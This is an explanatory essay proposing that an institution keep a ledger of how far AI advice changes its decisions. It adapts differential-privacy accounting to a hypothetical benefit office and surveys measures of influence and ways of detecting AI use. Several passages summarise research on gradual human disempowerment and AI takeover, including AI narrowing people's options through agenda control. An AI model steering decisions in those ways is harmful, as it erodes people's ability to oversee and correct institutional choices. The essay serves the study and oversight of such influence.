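# How an institution could keep its own account of AI influence on its decisions

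## The problem and the privacy method it borrows

An influence ledger is a running record that an institution keeps of how far AI advice changes its decisions, with every AI product counted in one total. Advice here means any AI output that reaches a person or process before a decision, such as a summary, score, draft letter, ranking or recommendation. Nobody appears to have published such a scheme for AI advice, so the case for one rests on analogy. The closest working model comes from privacy research, where a person's browser or phone can keep count of how much it has revealed to companies that ask it for data, and can stop when the count reaches a limit. Differential privacy, the theory behind those counts, has exact definitions and proven rules for adding them up, but only part of the theory applies to advice.

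### Four sources of advice in one office

A hypothetical housing-benefit office decides 12,000 claims a year, about 1,000 a month. AI advice reaches its officers by four routes. The office has bought an official assistant that summarizes each claimant's file in one page. The supplier of its case software has switched on a scoring feature that marks claims likely to contain errors. Some officers ask chatbots questions on their own phones, and the office neither pays for this use nor sees it. A consulting firm whose staff draft with their own AI tools has delivered a report on the backlog that includes a checklist for sorting claims.

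A self-employed cleaner with irregular earnings submits a claim. The one-page summary opens by noting a missing bank statement, and the score is amber. The officer, unsure of the rule, asks a chatbot, whose answer stresses three months of accounts. The consultants' checklist has put self-employed claimants in the slow queue, so when the officer opens the file, the deadline for further evidence is two days away. The officer refuses the claim. None of the four outputs recommended a refusal, but if any one of them had been missing, the officer might well have phoned the claimant and asked for the statement.

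Suppose that each route changes the outcome of one decision in a hundred, or 120 a year. The total is 480, or 4% of everything the office decides, if the four routes affect different claims, and 120 if they all affect the same ones. No vendor can tell which total is right. The assistant's maker knows what summaries it produced but usually not what the officer then did. The scoring vendor may see outcomes, since its feature is part of the case software, but it can't see what happens in the chatbots. A chatbot company sees a question from a private account, and nothing marks it as part of a benefit decision. The company behind the consultants' tools has a consulting firm as its customer and may never have heard of the office. Each vendor could audit its own product in good faith and report a negligible effect.

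Small effects are also hard to spot from inside. If the office approves about seven claims in ten, the difference in approval rate between one half-year of 6,000 decisions and the next has a standard error of roughly 0.8 percentage points from chance alone. If a product pushed approvals down by one point, the office could not reliably distinguish the drop from chance. If four products each pushed approvals down by one point, the total drop would be clear, but the office could not tell from it which product was responsible, or whether the cause was a product at all.

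*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, raises a much larger version of this worry. It argues that people could lose their hold over economies, states and cultures through many small steps, even without a takeover or any AI system seeking power. According to the paper, institutions have served human interests partly because they needed human participation to function, and that need shrinks as machines do more of the work and make more of the decisions. One can doubt this forecast and still accept that control can be lost in small steps. A benefit office is also a far easier case than a civilisation, because somebody can count its decisions.

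### What differential privacy guarantees

Privacy researchers met the same problem decades ago with data releases. One early remedy, k-anonymity, blurs a dataset until every record looks the same as at least k − 1 others on the details that might identify someone, such as age and postcode. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) shows how this protection can fail when two releases are combined. In its example, a state employer and a credit-repair company each release records blurred into groups of four, and Marcia is in both datasets. In each release, four records, including hers, share her blurred age and postcode, and each has a different credit score. Only one score, 613, appears in both groups, so it must be hers. Either publisher could have checked its own release and found nothing wrong, because the harm came from combining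 the two, which neither was examining.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, deals with this by measuring the change that one person's data can make. It applies to procedures that take in data and give out an answer with some randomness in it, for instance a count with a little noise added. Run the procedure on a dataset D, and then on a dataset D′ that differs from D in one person's record. The procedure A satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible answers,

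P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one person changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, so someone who sees the output learns very little about whether a given person was in the data. At ε = 1 it is about 2.7. At ε = 0 the output does not depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but useless. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) puts typical choices below 1 for ordinary statistics and as high as 10 for training deep-learning models. At ε = 10 the factor exceeds 22,000, and the formal guarantee is very loose.

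Differential privacy compares the result of an analysis with and without one person's record, regardless of whether the result is good or bad for that person. A study that links smoking to disease may raise a smoker's insurance premium, but this is not a privacy loss under the definition, because the premium would have risen whether or not that smoker took part.

### How the losses add up

The useful property for a ledger is composition, the rules for adding up privacy loss over many uses. Under basic composition, k uses of the same data, each with loss ε, have a total loss of at most kε. Someone can therefore fix a total in advance and divide it among analyses. A total of 0.5 allows five analyses at 0.1 each. Exceeding the total weakens the guarantee gradually. If the five analyses add up to 0.55, the factor e^ε in the guarantee rises from 1.65 to 1.73.

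Addition gives the worst case, and over many uses the worst case is very unlikely. Some answers make it look more probable that a person is in the data and others make it look less probable, so the losses partly cancel. The advanced composition theorem, which Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, credit to Dwork and co-authors, puts a number on the cancelling. If one accepts a small probability δ′ that the bound fails, the total loss over k uses is at most

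ε′ = ε · √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

For small ε the first term dominates, and it grows with the square root of k where plain addition grows with k itself. With δ′ set at one in a million, the two rules give:

| Uses (k) | Loss per use (ε) | Basic total | Advanced total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 12,000 | 0.01 | 120 | 7.0 |

The advanced formula gives a looser bound than the basic one for a handful of uses, but a much tighter one for thousands. Both bounds hold, so an accountant takes whichever is smaller. Kairouz and colleagues later worked out the exact limit, so no tighter rule is possible for the general case.

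The theorem lets each query depend on the answers to earlier ones, as happens when an analyst follows up a surprising result. But it requires every use to draw fresh randomness, independent of the rest. AI products that share one underlying model may well lack that independence, and without it the losses may not cancel out.

The total privacy loss is even smaller when each analysis uses different people's records. If a hospital splits its records by department, no patient appears in two departments, and a separate analysis runs on each, then the total loss is the largest loss from any single analysis rather than the sum of the losses.

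### Noise at the source

In the central model, a trusted body collects the true data and adds the noise before publishing results. A health agency that finds 600 people in 1,000 with some condition might publish 598 or 603. The results are accurate, but the arrangement fails if the agency leaks the true data or lies.

In the local model, people randomise their own data before releasing it, so they don't need to trust the collector, who never holds the true data. The classic procedure, randomised response, dates from a 1965 paper by Stanley Warner and needs only a coin. Each person is asked a sensitive yes-or-no question and flips the coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

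A person whose true answer is yes therefore reports yes with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. A person whose true answer is no reports yes with probability 0.25, from the second coin alone. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and the two probabilities of reporting no differ by the same factor, so the procedure satisfies differential privacy with ε = ln 3, about 1.10. Anyone who reports yes can attribute it to the coin, but the collector can still estimate the group's rate because the coins' probabilities are known. If 550 of 1,000 people report yes, about 250 of those reports came from the second coin and the other 300 came from the 500 or so people who answered truthfully, so the true rate is about 60%. An employer could use the same procedure to ask staff about private chatbots.

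This method gives up accuracy. Its estimate of 60% has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, while the trusted agency's published count was off by a few tenths of a point.

Randomising an answer before sending it protects that answer, but doesn't stop a hundred companies from asking a hundred questions. If the answers carry separate noise, the privacy losses accumulate like any others. The person who answers can keep a running total, but no single company can, since each knows only what it asked.

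### A budget in the browser

*Cookie Monster* (Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues, 2024) builds an account of this kind into Google's Chrome browser for use in advertising. Advertisers want to know which ads lead to purchases, and for years they did this by tracking people from site to site. As browser makers blocked that tracking, they proposed a substitute in which the browser stores the ads a person has seen, matches them to a purchase on request, and sends an encrypted report. A trusted service then totals many people's reports and adds the noise.

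Cookie Monster divides a browser's history into periods, a week each in most of the tests. Every site that asks for reports has its own budget for each period. In the paper's example, a fictional user named Ann sees Nike shoe ads in the first and second of four periods and buys a $70 pair in the fourth, when Nike's site requests a report. Nike has already used up its budget for the first period, so the browser leaves that ad out. It uses the ad from the second period, which still has budget, and deducts only 0.7ε because the noise allows for purchases of up to $100 and Ann spent $70. The browser deducts nothing for the third period, which has no relevant ad, or for the fourth, which contains only the purchase Nike already knows about.

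Nike receives an encrypted report of the same size and shape as any other, so it can't see that a blank has replaced the first ad. The browser can't disclose that a budget has run out, because that would reveal something about what Ann had seen. Ann can open a dashboard that lists the privacy loss to each site.

The main result is a gain of 1.16 to 2.88 times in query accuracy over a modified version of Google's Attribution Reporting API, an earlier interface of the same type. Tholoniat and colleagues had altered this baseline to protect everything a device did in a period, whereas Google's own version protected only single events, which is a weaker guarantee. Both systems in the comparison therefore gave the same guarantee, and the gain came from deducting less from the privacy budget when a person's data contributed little or nothing. Budgets last longer that way, and fewer reports come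 back with blanks. On a synthetic dataset with 16 million users, average budget use was up to 206 times lower than the baseline's. The team also tested a design modelled on a proposal from Meta and Mozilla, which keeps one central budget for the whole population. It completed 3 of 80 queries before the budget ran out. These tests used synthetic data and stored advertising logs, so they are good evidence about how the system manages privacy budgets, but they don't show whether people read the dashboard.

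A similar saving is possible with advice. An office that charged its ledger every time an AI summary was open on the screen would reach any limit within weeks, much as the central budget did. Charging only when the summary made a difference to the decision would leave room for the cases that matter, but it is much harder to do.

Silent refusals also distort an advertiser's totals, because they leave blanks that the advertiser cannot locate. Cookie Monster partly remedies this with a second, noisy count of how many reports in a batch might have been affected. The count uses some extra privacy budget, but it lets the advertiser discard results whose possible error is too large.

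*Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting* (McMillan, Javidbakht and colleagues, 2022) describes a design from Apple in which the user's phone limits the total privacy loss from all the data that leaves it and checks that each question belongs to an approved class. One aim was that an analyst's honest mistake might leave the analyst without useful results but would never reduce the user's privacy.

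The web standards consortium W3C has since adopted Cookie Monster's accounting in a draft standard, *Attribution Level 1* (2026). The draft adds a shared limit across all sites to the separate budgets, in case sites pool what they learn. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Caulfield and colleagues, 2025) proved that separate budgets can give less protection than claimed even when sites do not collude. The draft has also adopted that paper's method of stopping hostile sites from using up the shared limit.

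### From data going out to advice coming in

An influence ledger applies the method to advice flowing into the benefit office from many vendors, rather than to private data flowing from its holder to many collectors, as in the browser. None of the privacy papers reverses the direction in this way, and the mathematics does not automatically justify doing so.

The benefit office is in a similar position to Ann's browser. The browser deals with every site that asks about Ann, while each site sees only its own requests. Likewise, the office is the only place where the summary, the score, the chatbot's answer and the consultants' checklist all come together. It can add up influence across vendors without their cooperation and without relying on what they report about their own products. The browser has an advantage, because every request must pass through an interface it controls. Even so, W3C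 lists as a critical limitation that the system captures only activity within the same browser, so it doesn't record an ad seen on another device. The office would similarly miss AI use on an officer's private phone, and that gap is probably wider.

The comparison of two worlds also applies to advice. Differential privacy bounds how much the probability of an output can change when one input changes, and we can likewise measure how much the probability of a decision changes when the advice is present. Suppose an officer would refuse a certain type of claim 20% of the time without the AI summary and 30% of the time with it. The ratio is 1.5, and its natural logarithm, about 0.41, measures the summary's influence on the same scale as ε.

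That number comes from a different source, though. In privacy, ε is known in advance because an engineer chooses how much noise to add and a proof derives ε from that choice. No vendor guarantees a limit on how far a summary can sway an officer, so the office would have to estimate the 20% and the 30% from its own decisions, with error bars. An estimate for typical claims is also a poor guide to the worst case, which is what ε bounds. The bookkeeping is still worth borrowing, but the browser's main protection, adding noise, is not. Noise in a published statistic hides individuals with a modest loss of accuracy, whereas noise in a summary of someone's rent arrears makes the summary worse.

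A total would also mean something different for benefit decisions because they can often be undone, whereas leaked data cannot be recalled. Once a site has learned something about Ann, later good conduct does not reduce the loss. Cookie Monster can offer a fresh budget each week only because each week brings fresh data. The benefits office can reopen the cleaner's claim, pay the arrears and withdraw the checklist, although a family that has lost its flat in the meantime gets little from the correction.

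The other, more fundamental difference is that less privacy loss is always better, other things equal, whereas advice may improve a decision. People may accept some privacy loss for the sake of useful statistics, but an unused privacy budget harms no one. If the assistant's summary picks out a disability premium that the officer had overlooked, the ledger should record influence, possibly a lot of it, and the claimant is better off. An office that drove its total to zero would lose this kind of help along with the bad advice. A high total therefore can't count as damage in the way a high ε does. It measures how much the office's decisions have come to depend on the vendors' products, and judging whether those decisions improved requires separate evidence.

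Advertisers already have some experience estimating influence. W3C warns that some people who see an ad would have bought the product anyway, so crediting the ad with their purchases overstates its effect. It recommends randomised trials for measuring the causal effect. Similarly, the officer who read the summary and refused the cleaner's claim might have refused it without the summary.

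## Deciding what counts as influence

To enter the cleaner's refusal in a ledger, the office has to put a number on how much the AI advice mattered. No published scheme prescribes a measure, and the obvious ones disagree widely even in a simple case. Suppose an AI product gives a yes-or-no answer on every claim. The office adopts that answer with probability 0.1 and otherwise follows its own judgement, which is yes half the time whatever the AI answered. The AI's influence on this office is anything from zero to 55%, depending on the measure.

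### The worst-case ratio

The most direct translation of differential privacy treats the advice as the input and the decision as the output. The charge is then the smallest ε for which

P[decision | one piece of advice] ≤ e^ε · P[same decision | any other advice].

When the AI answers yes, the office approves with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. When the AI answers no, the probability is 0.45. So ε = ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. This is randomised response again. Its two probabilities are given as ½ + α and ½ − α in lecture slides from the University of Washington, and here α is 0.05. In privacy work, an ε of 0.20 would count as a strong guarantee.

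The problem comes from combining the bounds on individual decisions. Over 1,000 decisions, roughly a month's work, basic composition gives a total of 200, and advanced composition gives about 78 if one accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the bound fails. Since e^78 is about 10^34, even the smaller bound rules out nothing of interest. Yet the expected effect is modest, at about 50 reversed decisions, because the office adopts the AI's answer about 100 times and would have reached the same answer anyway in half of those cases.

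Both totals correctly compare a whole run of decisions under one set of AI answers with the same run under the opposite set, but the office has little reason to make that comparison. The figure of 200 is exact for a month of 1,000 approvals, comparing an AI that always answers yes with one that always answers no. Even if the AI answers yes every time, the probability of such a month is about 10^−260. A privacy guarantee has to cover such unlikely cases because it is a promise to everyone in the data, but an office reviewing its year can ignore them.

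The office could avoid the addition by asking about one claimant's advice at a time. Each piece of advice affects one decision, so the largest loss would stay at 0.20, as with the hospital whose departments share no patients. But a vendor's model update may change the advice on every claim at once, and an influence ledger ought to cover that.

Fixed rules cause a worse problem. Suppose the office refuses any claim with a red score and decides the rest on the file. A claim that would otherwise succeed has a probability of approval of 0 with a red score and 1 without it, so the ratio, and therefore ε, is infinite. Under any fixed rule, ε is infinite if advice can reverse even one decision and zero if it can't.

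*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) explains that privacy systems get finite values of ε from random choices that the data holder controls. To guarantee an ε of 0.20, the benefit office would have to use a small lottery on each claim to decide whether to follow the AI. A public body could seldom justify that to a claimant who had lost.

Without the lottery, the office again has only a statistical estimate, like the 0.41 for the summary that raised refusals from 20% to 30%. If each officer would always decide the same file the same way, that summary changed the decision on at least one claim in ten and may have had no effect on the rest, so 0.41 describes the group rather than any individual claim. Without the guarantee, the office has little reason to prefer a log ratio to a plain count of changed decisions.

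### Counting reversals

Let u be the share of decisions that advice changed from refusal to approval, and d the share it changed from approval to refusal. The net change rate is u − d and the gross change rate is u + d. If the AI in the example answers yes half the time, about 25 decisions go each way, so the net rate is zero and the gross rate is 5%. If it always answers no, all 50 become refusals, so the net rate is −5 percentage points and the gross rate is still 5%.

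The two rates have diverged in criminal sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened when judges began to see risk scores for defendants. Judges changed their sentencing, but incarceration did not detectably fall. According to Stevenson's abstract for Harvard's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), this was because defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones. A ledger of net effects on incarceration would have shown roughly no change, even though the scores changed how long some people spent in prison.

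For yes-or-no decisions, then, the gross change rate seems the better main measure, though it is harder to obtain. The net rate requires only the approval rates of two comparable groups, one with advice and one without, while the gross rate depends on how the same claim would have been decided with and without advice.

Agreement with the AI is much easier to count, but it is a poor substitute. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight reported an agreement fraction, the share of decisions that match the AI's. In the example that share is 55%, but it would be 50% in an office that never looked at the AI. Eight studies also reported a switch fraction, the share of decisions that people change after they see the advice. This is much closer to a gross change rate, but it requires a first answer given without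 the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies collected that answer, but the benefit office does not, because the summary opens with the file. Twenty of the studies tested novices, so their rates may not apply to officers who know the regulations.

The measures for the same office line up as follows.

| Measure | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Decisions that match the AI's answer | 55% |
| Decisions in which the office adopts the AI's answer | 10% |
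| Gross change rate | 5% |
| Net change rate, if the AI answers yes half the time | 0 |
| Net change rate, if the AI always answers no | −5 points |
| Worst-case ratio for one decision | ε ≈ 0.20 |

### When the decision is an amount

Many of the office's decisions are amounts. To assess the cleaner's claim, an officer has to estimate weekly earnings. Say the officer first puts them at £100, the AI suggests £140, and the officer settles on £130. Psychologists who study advice-taking would compute the weight of advice:

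(final − initial) / (advice − initial) = (130 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.75.

A weight of advice of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means the officer adopted it outright. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested expertise. An officer at 0.75 is well above all three averages, though the participants were doing laboratory tasks such as guessing the distance between two cities.

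The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, dropped 2.33% of its answers for this reason. It also required the final estimate to lie between the first estimate and the advice.

Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that a mean weight of 0.3 can come from people who always move 30% of the way towards the advice, or from people who adopt it completely in 30% of cases and ignore it in the rest. Under the second pattern, the AI sets the income of three claimants in ten. In their experiment, where 89 people estimated proportions of coloured pixels, averaging their own estimates with the advice was the most common strategy, but an office would have to check the distribution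 of weights in its own decisions.

The method of averaging can also change how much influence an institution finds. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people play city managers who made forecasts, received numbers labelled as AI advice and then revised their forecasts. In the rounds with only the employer's AI, a single weight on the advice, fitted to everyone, was 0.65, while the average of each person's own weights was 0.38. The first method counts rounds more heavily when the person's forecast and the AI's were far apart, and the second left out rounds where they were very close. An office could therefore use the same records to report that its staff mostly follow the AI or that they mostly don't. It should choose the formula before it sees the data.

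When participants had both an employer's AI and a personal one, the fitted weights were 0.37 for the employer's AI, 0.28 for the personal AI, and 0.35 for the participants' own first forecast. Someone who saw only one vendor's figure would not have known that the two products together had about two-thirds of the weight.

The weight of advice is a ratio, so it has no units. With a weight of 0.75 and a gap of £4, an award moves by £3 at most. When a decision sets an amount, the ledger should record the shift, here £30 a week, next to the weight.

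### Compared with what?

The ε of 0.20 came from comparing an AI that answers yes with one that answers no. Comparing advice with no advice gives a smaller figure for the same example office. Without AI, the office approves half its claims, so the ratios are 0.55/0.5 and 0.5/0.45. The larger has a logarithm of about 0.105, roughly half the earlier figure.

The office can learn how far its decisions are its own by comparing them with those it would have made with no advice. Comparing them with those it would have made with different advice shows what would happen if the vendor replaced its model overnight, or if the office had bought a rival product, which is more useful to know before renewing a contract. The office shouldn't add the results of the two comparisons into one total.

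The no-advice baseline also changes. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026), the closest formal treatment of this problem, models a person who follows an AI adviser in some share of choices and otherwise acts as they would have alone. That share is the 10% in the table, and in the model it can grow with use. If each message closes one hundredth of the remaining gap to full compliance, and the effect doesn't fade between messages, a share of 10% reaches about 46% after 50 messages. The growth rate is an assumption, so this isn't a forecast for any real office, but it shows why a single test at purchase can't replace a running record.

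Oberman assumes that the unassisted person doesn't change, and lists this as a limitation because skills fade with disuse. In a benefit office, such changes could raise or lower the measured charge. Officers who have forgotten the regulations will decide differently when the assistant is off, which raises the charge. But officers may also absorb the AI's habits. If years of amber scores have taught them to distrust self-employed claimants, they will refuse the cleaner even with the score switched off, and the charge will be zero when the AI's influence is greatest. An office could guard against this by having officers decide a set of old files before a product arrives and keeping the results as a dated baseline.

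AI can influence how a decision is made without changing the outcome. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a rational decision-maker who hears advice and then chooses how much further evidence to pay for. Advice can make the final decision worse if it makes that person confident enough to skip a valuable search but isn't accurate enough to replace it. The paper recommends tracking what people look up as well as what they decide. In the cleaner's case, the officer never phoned for the bank statement. If the claim would have failed anyway, the charge is zero, but the file contains less evidence and a wrong refusal would be harder to spot. Counting phone calls and evidence requests per claim would reveal some of these skipped searches.

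### Weighting by stakes

A plain change rate gives a £2 adjustment the same weight as a decision that makes a family lose its home. Oberman concedes that total variation, the distance the model uses, has the same weakness because it can't distinguish a small displacement from a catastrophic one with the same probability.

Suppose an institution makes 1,000 decisions a month, 990 with £100 at stake in each and ten with £10,000 at stake in each. In March, advice reverses 20 of the small decisions. In April, it reverses ten small ones and five large ones. The gross change rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, but the rate weighted by the money at stake rises from about 1% to about 26%.

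Weighting decisions by money is crude because it ignores whether the office can undo a decision in time, which matters more than the sum to a tenant facing eviction. Effects can also build up when one decision leads to another, as when a refusal leads to arrears and then to a lost tenancy. Oberman calculates that advice that redirects 5% of steps could reduce the total value by up to half over about ten steps, because an early wrong turn affects everything after it.

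The office also can't measure reliance on routine claims and assume that it holds for serious ones. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people rely less on wrong AI advice when a mistake would have worse consequences, as in an email to the boss. But people rely on AI more when they lack expertise and as tasks get harder. High-stakes claims are often hard, so it is difficult to guess whether an estimate based on routine claims would be too high or too low. Even a weighted average can hide one decisive case among a thousand, so the office would do well to list its largest suspected reversals individually.

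### Clerk, team or institution

The same 50 reversals can be spread very differently across an office. If the office has ten teams with 100 decisions each, nine teams might have one reversal apiece and the tenth might have 41. The office would report that 5% of its decisions were reversed, even though one team had handed over much of its work. AI use in experiments is often this uneven. In the part of the forecasting game where participants had to type a code to see the personal AI's number, Liu and Sinchaisri found that 20 of the 69 participants never obtained it in ten rounds and three obtained it every time.

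Figures for smaller units are noisier. If a clerk decides 400 claims a year and has a true gross change rate of 5%, the measured rate could easily fall anywhere from 3% to 7% by chance, even if every reversal were visible. The team is probably the smallest unit the benefit office can track reliably.

AI may also influence a clerk without influencing the institution. If supervisors catch 30 of the 50 reversals and restore the original outcome, the rate of influence is 5% for the clerks and 2% for the office. The consultants' checklist influences the institution even though no clerk consults it about a particular claim, because it has already become office procedure. A trial that switches off the summary for some claims would leave the checklist in force for all of them, so only a comparison at the level of the whole office can detect its influence.

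### Who is able to decide

Another approach ignores individual decisions and examines who has the power to make them. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, starts from social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would take away that power. The report proposes tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them.

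On a panel of three officers that reviews disputed refusals by majority vote, any two officers form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are three such coalitions, all human. If an AI system takes over one seat, two of the three coalitions include it. Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement. Disenfranchisement is removing people from decisions, as when the office lets software settle small overpayments without an officer. The end state in their model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice.

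The remaining route is agenda control, where AI shapes which options reach the people who decide. Boudreaux, in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), calls it the most subtle of the three because people don't know about options that have already been removed. Oberman traces the idea to Bachrach and Baratz, who in 1962 added it to Robert Dahl's definition of power as getting someone to do what they would not otherwise do. It fits the cleaner's claim fairly well, since the checklist took up the weeks when an officer could have asked for the missing statement.

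The coalition metrics would help the benefit office notice when software acquires formal authority, but they don't measure influence in the ledger's sense. An officer who accepts every recommendation is still a human member of the coalition, and the panel of three looks the same whether advice changes none of its decisions or half of them. The RAND interview also suggests tracking how often people override the AI over time. A falling override rate is a reasonable prompt to investigate, but like the agreement fraction, it can't show whether the AI has improved or the officers have stopped checking.

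To detect agenda control, the office would need to know which options the AI leaves out. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) models the limits that vendors' settings place on AI recommendations. It runs a system repeatedly on the same scenario, with neutral wording, and records how often the system recommends each action. The office could adapt this method by running 50 old files through the assistant 20 times each. If the assistant never suggests phoning the claimant, and officers working without it phoned in a fifth of those cases, it has probably narrowed the choices of the officers who use it.

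### The objection that AI can empower its users

Recording AI influence in a ledger need not imply that the influence is bad. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, objects that many proposed measures fail to separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone uses AI to write their code, for example, they have not necessarily lost any control that matters. Boudreaux told RAND that AI had in many ways increased his agency, because he could now build apps and simulations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on disempowerment in real conversations with AI, holds that deferring to AI is neither a sign of disempowerment nor a problem in itself. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still lists, as a research priority, how to distinguish helpful augmentation from the displacement of human influence.

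Some writers reject the distinction. *human empowerment in an ai society* counts any loss of human causal influence over decisions as disempowerment. On that view, a high charge would be bad in itself. This seems too strong, since an assistant that spots an overlooked disability premium helps the officer make the correct award, which the officer already wants to do.

There is some merit in the earlier reply that a ledger measures dependence and leaves harm to other evidence. Oberman considers a benevolent adviser that always recommends what the person would have done anyway. The person loses nothing, but would follow bad advice just as readily if the adviser began to give it. An office that adopts every AI answer is similarly exposed to the vendor's next update, however good the answers have been so far.

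But the same example shows that the reply is too strong. The benevolent adviser reverses no decisions, so its gross change rate is zero even though dependence on it may be total. Conversely, an officer who reads about the premium in the summary, checks the regulation and corrects the award adds to the charge without depending much on the assistant. Oberman's model leaves out this kind of use, in which a person draws on advice to form their own plan. The charge therefore measures the difference that advice has made so far, and the office has to test separately for dependence, which is about the difference advice could make.

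*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests one such test, which is to send reviewers examples they ought to flag and see whether they do. The benefit office could do this by putting wrong summaries into training files. A commenter on the post cautions that this mostly catches the failures one expects, and misses institutional causes such as staff who notice a problem but fear liability if they act. Moon and Boudreaux recommend assessing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. The office could start by working without the assistant for a few days a year.

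Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that distinguish good reliance on AI from bad, which could supply the separate evidence on harm. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. If a careful recheck of the month's 50 reversals found that 40 had corrected an officer's mistake and ten had introduced one, the ledger would still record all 50 as AI influence, so it needs another column for correctness.

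## Finding the AI advice an institution receives

An influence ledger can account only for AI advice that the office knows about. If an officer asks a private chatbot about the cleaner's earnings and nobody records it, the refusal will appear in the ledger as the officer's unaided judgement. The office will also want to compare advised decisions with unadvised ones, and this error puts AI-assisted decisions in the unadvised group. Before it estimates influence, the office therefore has to establish exposure, meaning that AI advice was present when the officer decided.

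### From the contract to the claim

Contracts and invoices cover the whole organisation and are easy to search. They would reveal the official assistant, with its price and start date. They would also reveal the consultants' report, but not the AI tools used to write it. A purchase is weak evidence of use, since an office may pay for 60 licences and have only 20 regular users.

Contract searches can also miss many uses of AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. About 80% of the IRS's listed AI uses involved some contracting, but as of May 2025 its procurement staff had not tried to review all existing contracts for AI. The staff warned that a keyword search could fail because a contract usually describes the result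 the agency wants, not the technology that produces it. Officials responsible for the contract with ID.me, an identity-checking company, told GAO they had not known that ID.me used AI. An official who had piloted keyword searches still thought them feasible. The benefit office has far fewer suppliers and could write to each one every year to ask which features use AI.

Account logs from a paid AI product usually show who used it and when, and sometimes the questions and answers. Network logs show which web addresses an office computer contacted, but encryption normally hides what the officer typed, so the office has to connect a visit to a claim by matching times. If an officer opened a chatbot at 10:42 and had only the cleaner's file open from 10:30 to 10:55, the question was probably about the cleaner. Matching is unreliable when three files are open, or when an officer looks up a rule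 in the morning and applies it all afternoon. It is also hard to tell from network logs whether an officer used an AI feature or just the larger product around it, because both may use the same address.

The case software's audit trail, a record of who opened or changed what and when, is the best source for the summary and the score because each entry already has a claim number. It can show that an amber score was on the screen at 10:31 and that the officer entered the refusal at 10:54. The order matters because a summary the officer first opened after deciding, to help write the letter, doesn't count as exposure. The trail can't show whether the officer read what was on the screen, so it will somewhat overcount exposure. This does little harm as long as nobody mistakes exposure for influence.

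Decision files hold the reasons, the evidence and the letter to the claimant. If the AI summary opened with the missing bank statement and the refusal cites it, the summary may have influenced the decision, though the officer might have noticed the gap anyway. The larger problem is that a file contains only what somebody saved. Many AI products write their text afresh each time, so a reviewer who opens the cleaner's file six months later may get a different summary from the one the officer read. The office should save the text as it appeared, with the product's name, version and time. This takes little work on the day, and the original text usually can't be recovered later.

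Text analysis looks for signs of AI drafting in notes and letters. It is unreliable for any single document but can still give a total, by the same correction that recovered the true rate from the coin flips in randomised response. Suppose a detector flags 80% of AI-drafted notes and wrongly flags 5% of those that officers wrote themselves. If it flags 275 notes out of 1,000, the estimated share of AI-drafted notes is

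(27.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 30%.

Thirty-five of the 275 flags would be false, so a single flag isn't enough reason to confront anyone. The overall estimate also depends on the false-alarm rate, which may be higher for benefit notes because they are full of stock phrases. If the rate is really 10%, the estimate falls to 25%. The method also detects AI drafting rather than AI advice. It misses an officer who takes a chatbot's view of the rule and writes the refusal in their own words, and it flags one who decides alone but has AI fix the grammar.

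Staff can report AI advice that no office system records, such as a conversation with a chatbot on the bus. But they forget, may prefer not to say, and can't report an AI feature they don't recognise as one. A short diary entry written the same day is likely to be more accurate than an annual survey.

For the four routes by which AI advice reached the cleaner's claim, the sources would probably do as follows.

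| Source | Official summary | Score in case software | Chatbot on private phone | Consultants' checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and invoices | Product found | Often missed | Missed | Report found, AI use missed |
| Account and network logs | Found, by user and time | Often missed | Missed on mobile data | Missed |
| Audit trail | Found, by claim | Found, by claim | Missed | Missed |
| Decision file | Found if saved | Found if saved | Found only if the officer noted it | Delay visible, cause not |
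| Text analysis | Only if copied into notes | Missed | Only if copied into notes | Weak hints in the report's wording |
| Staff reports | Found | Found if staff know it is AI | Found if staff are willing | Rarely found |

### Advice that leaves no record

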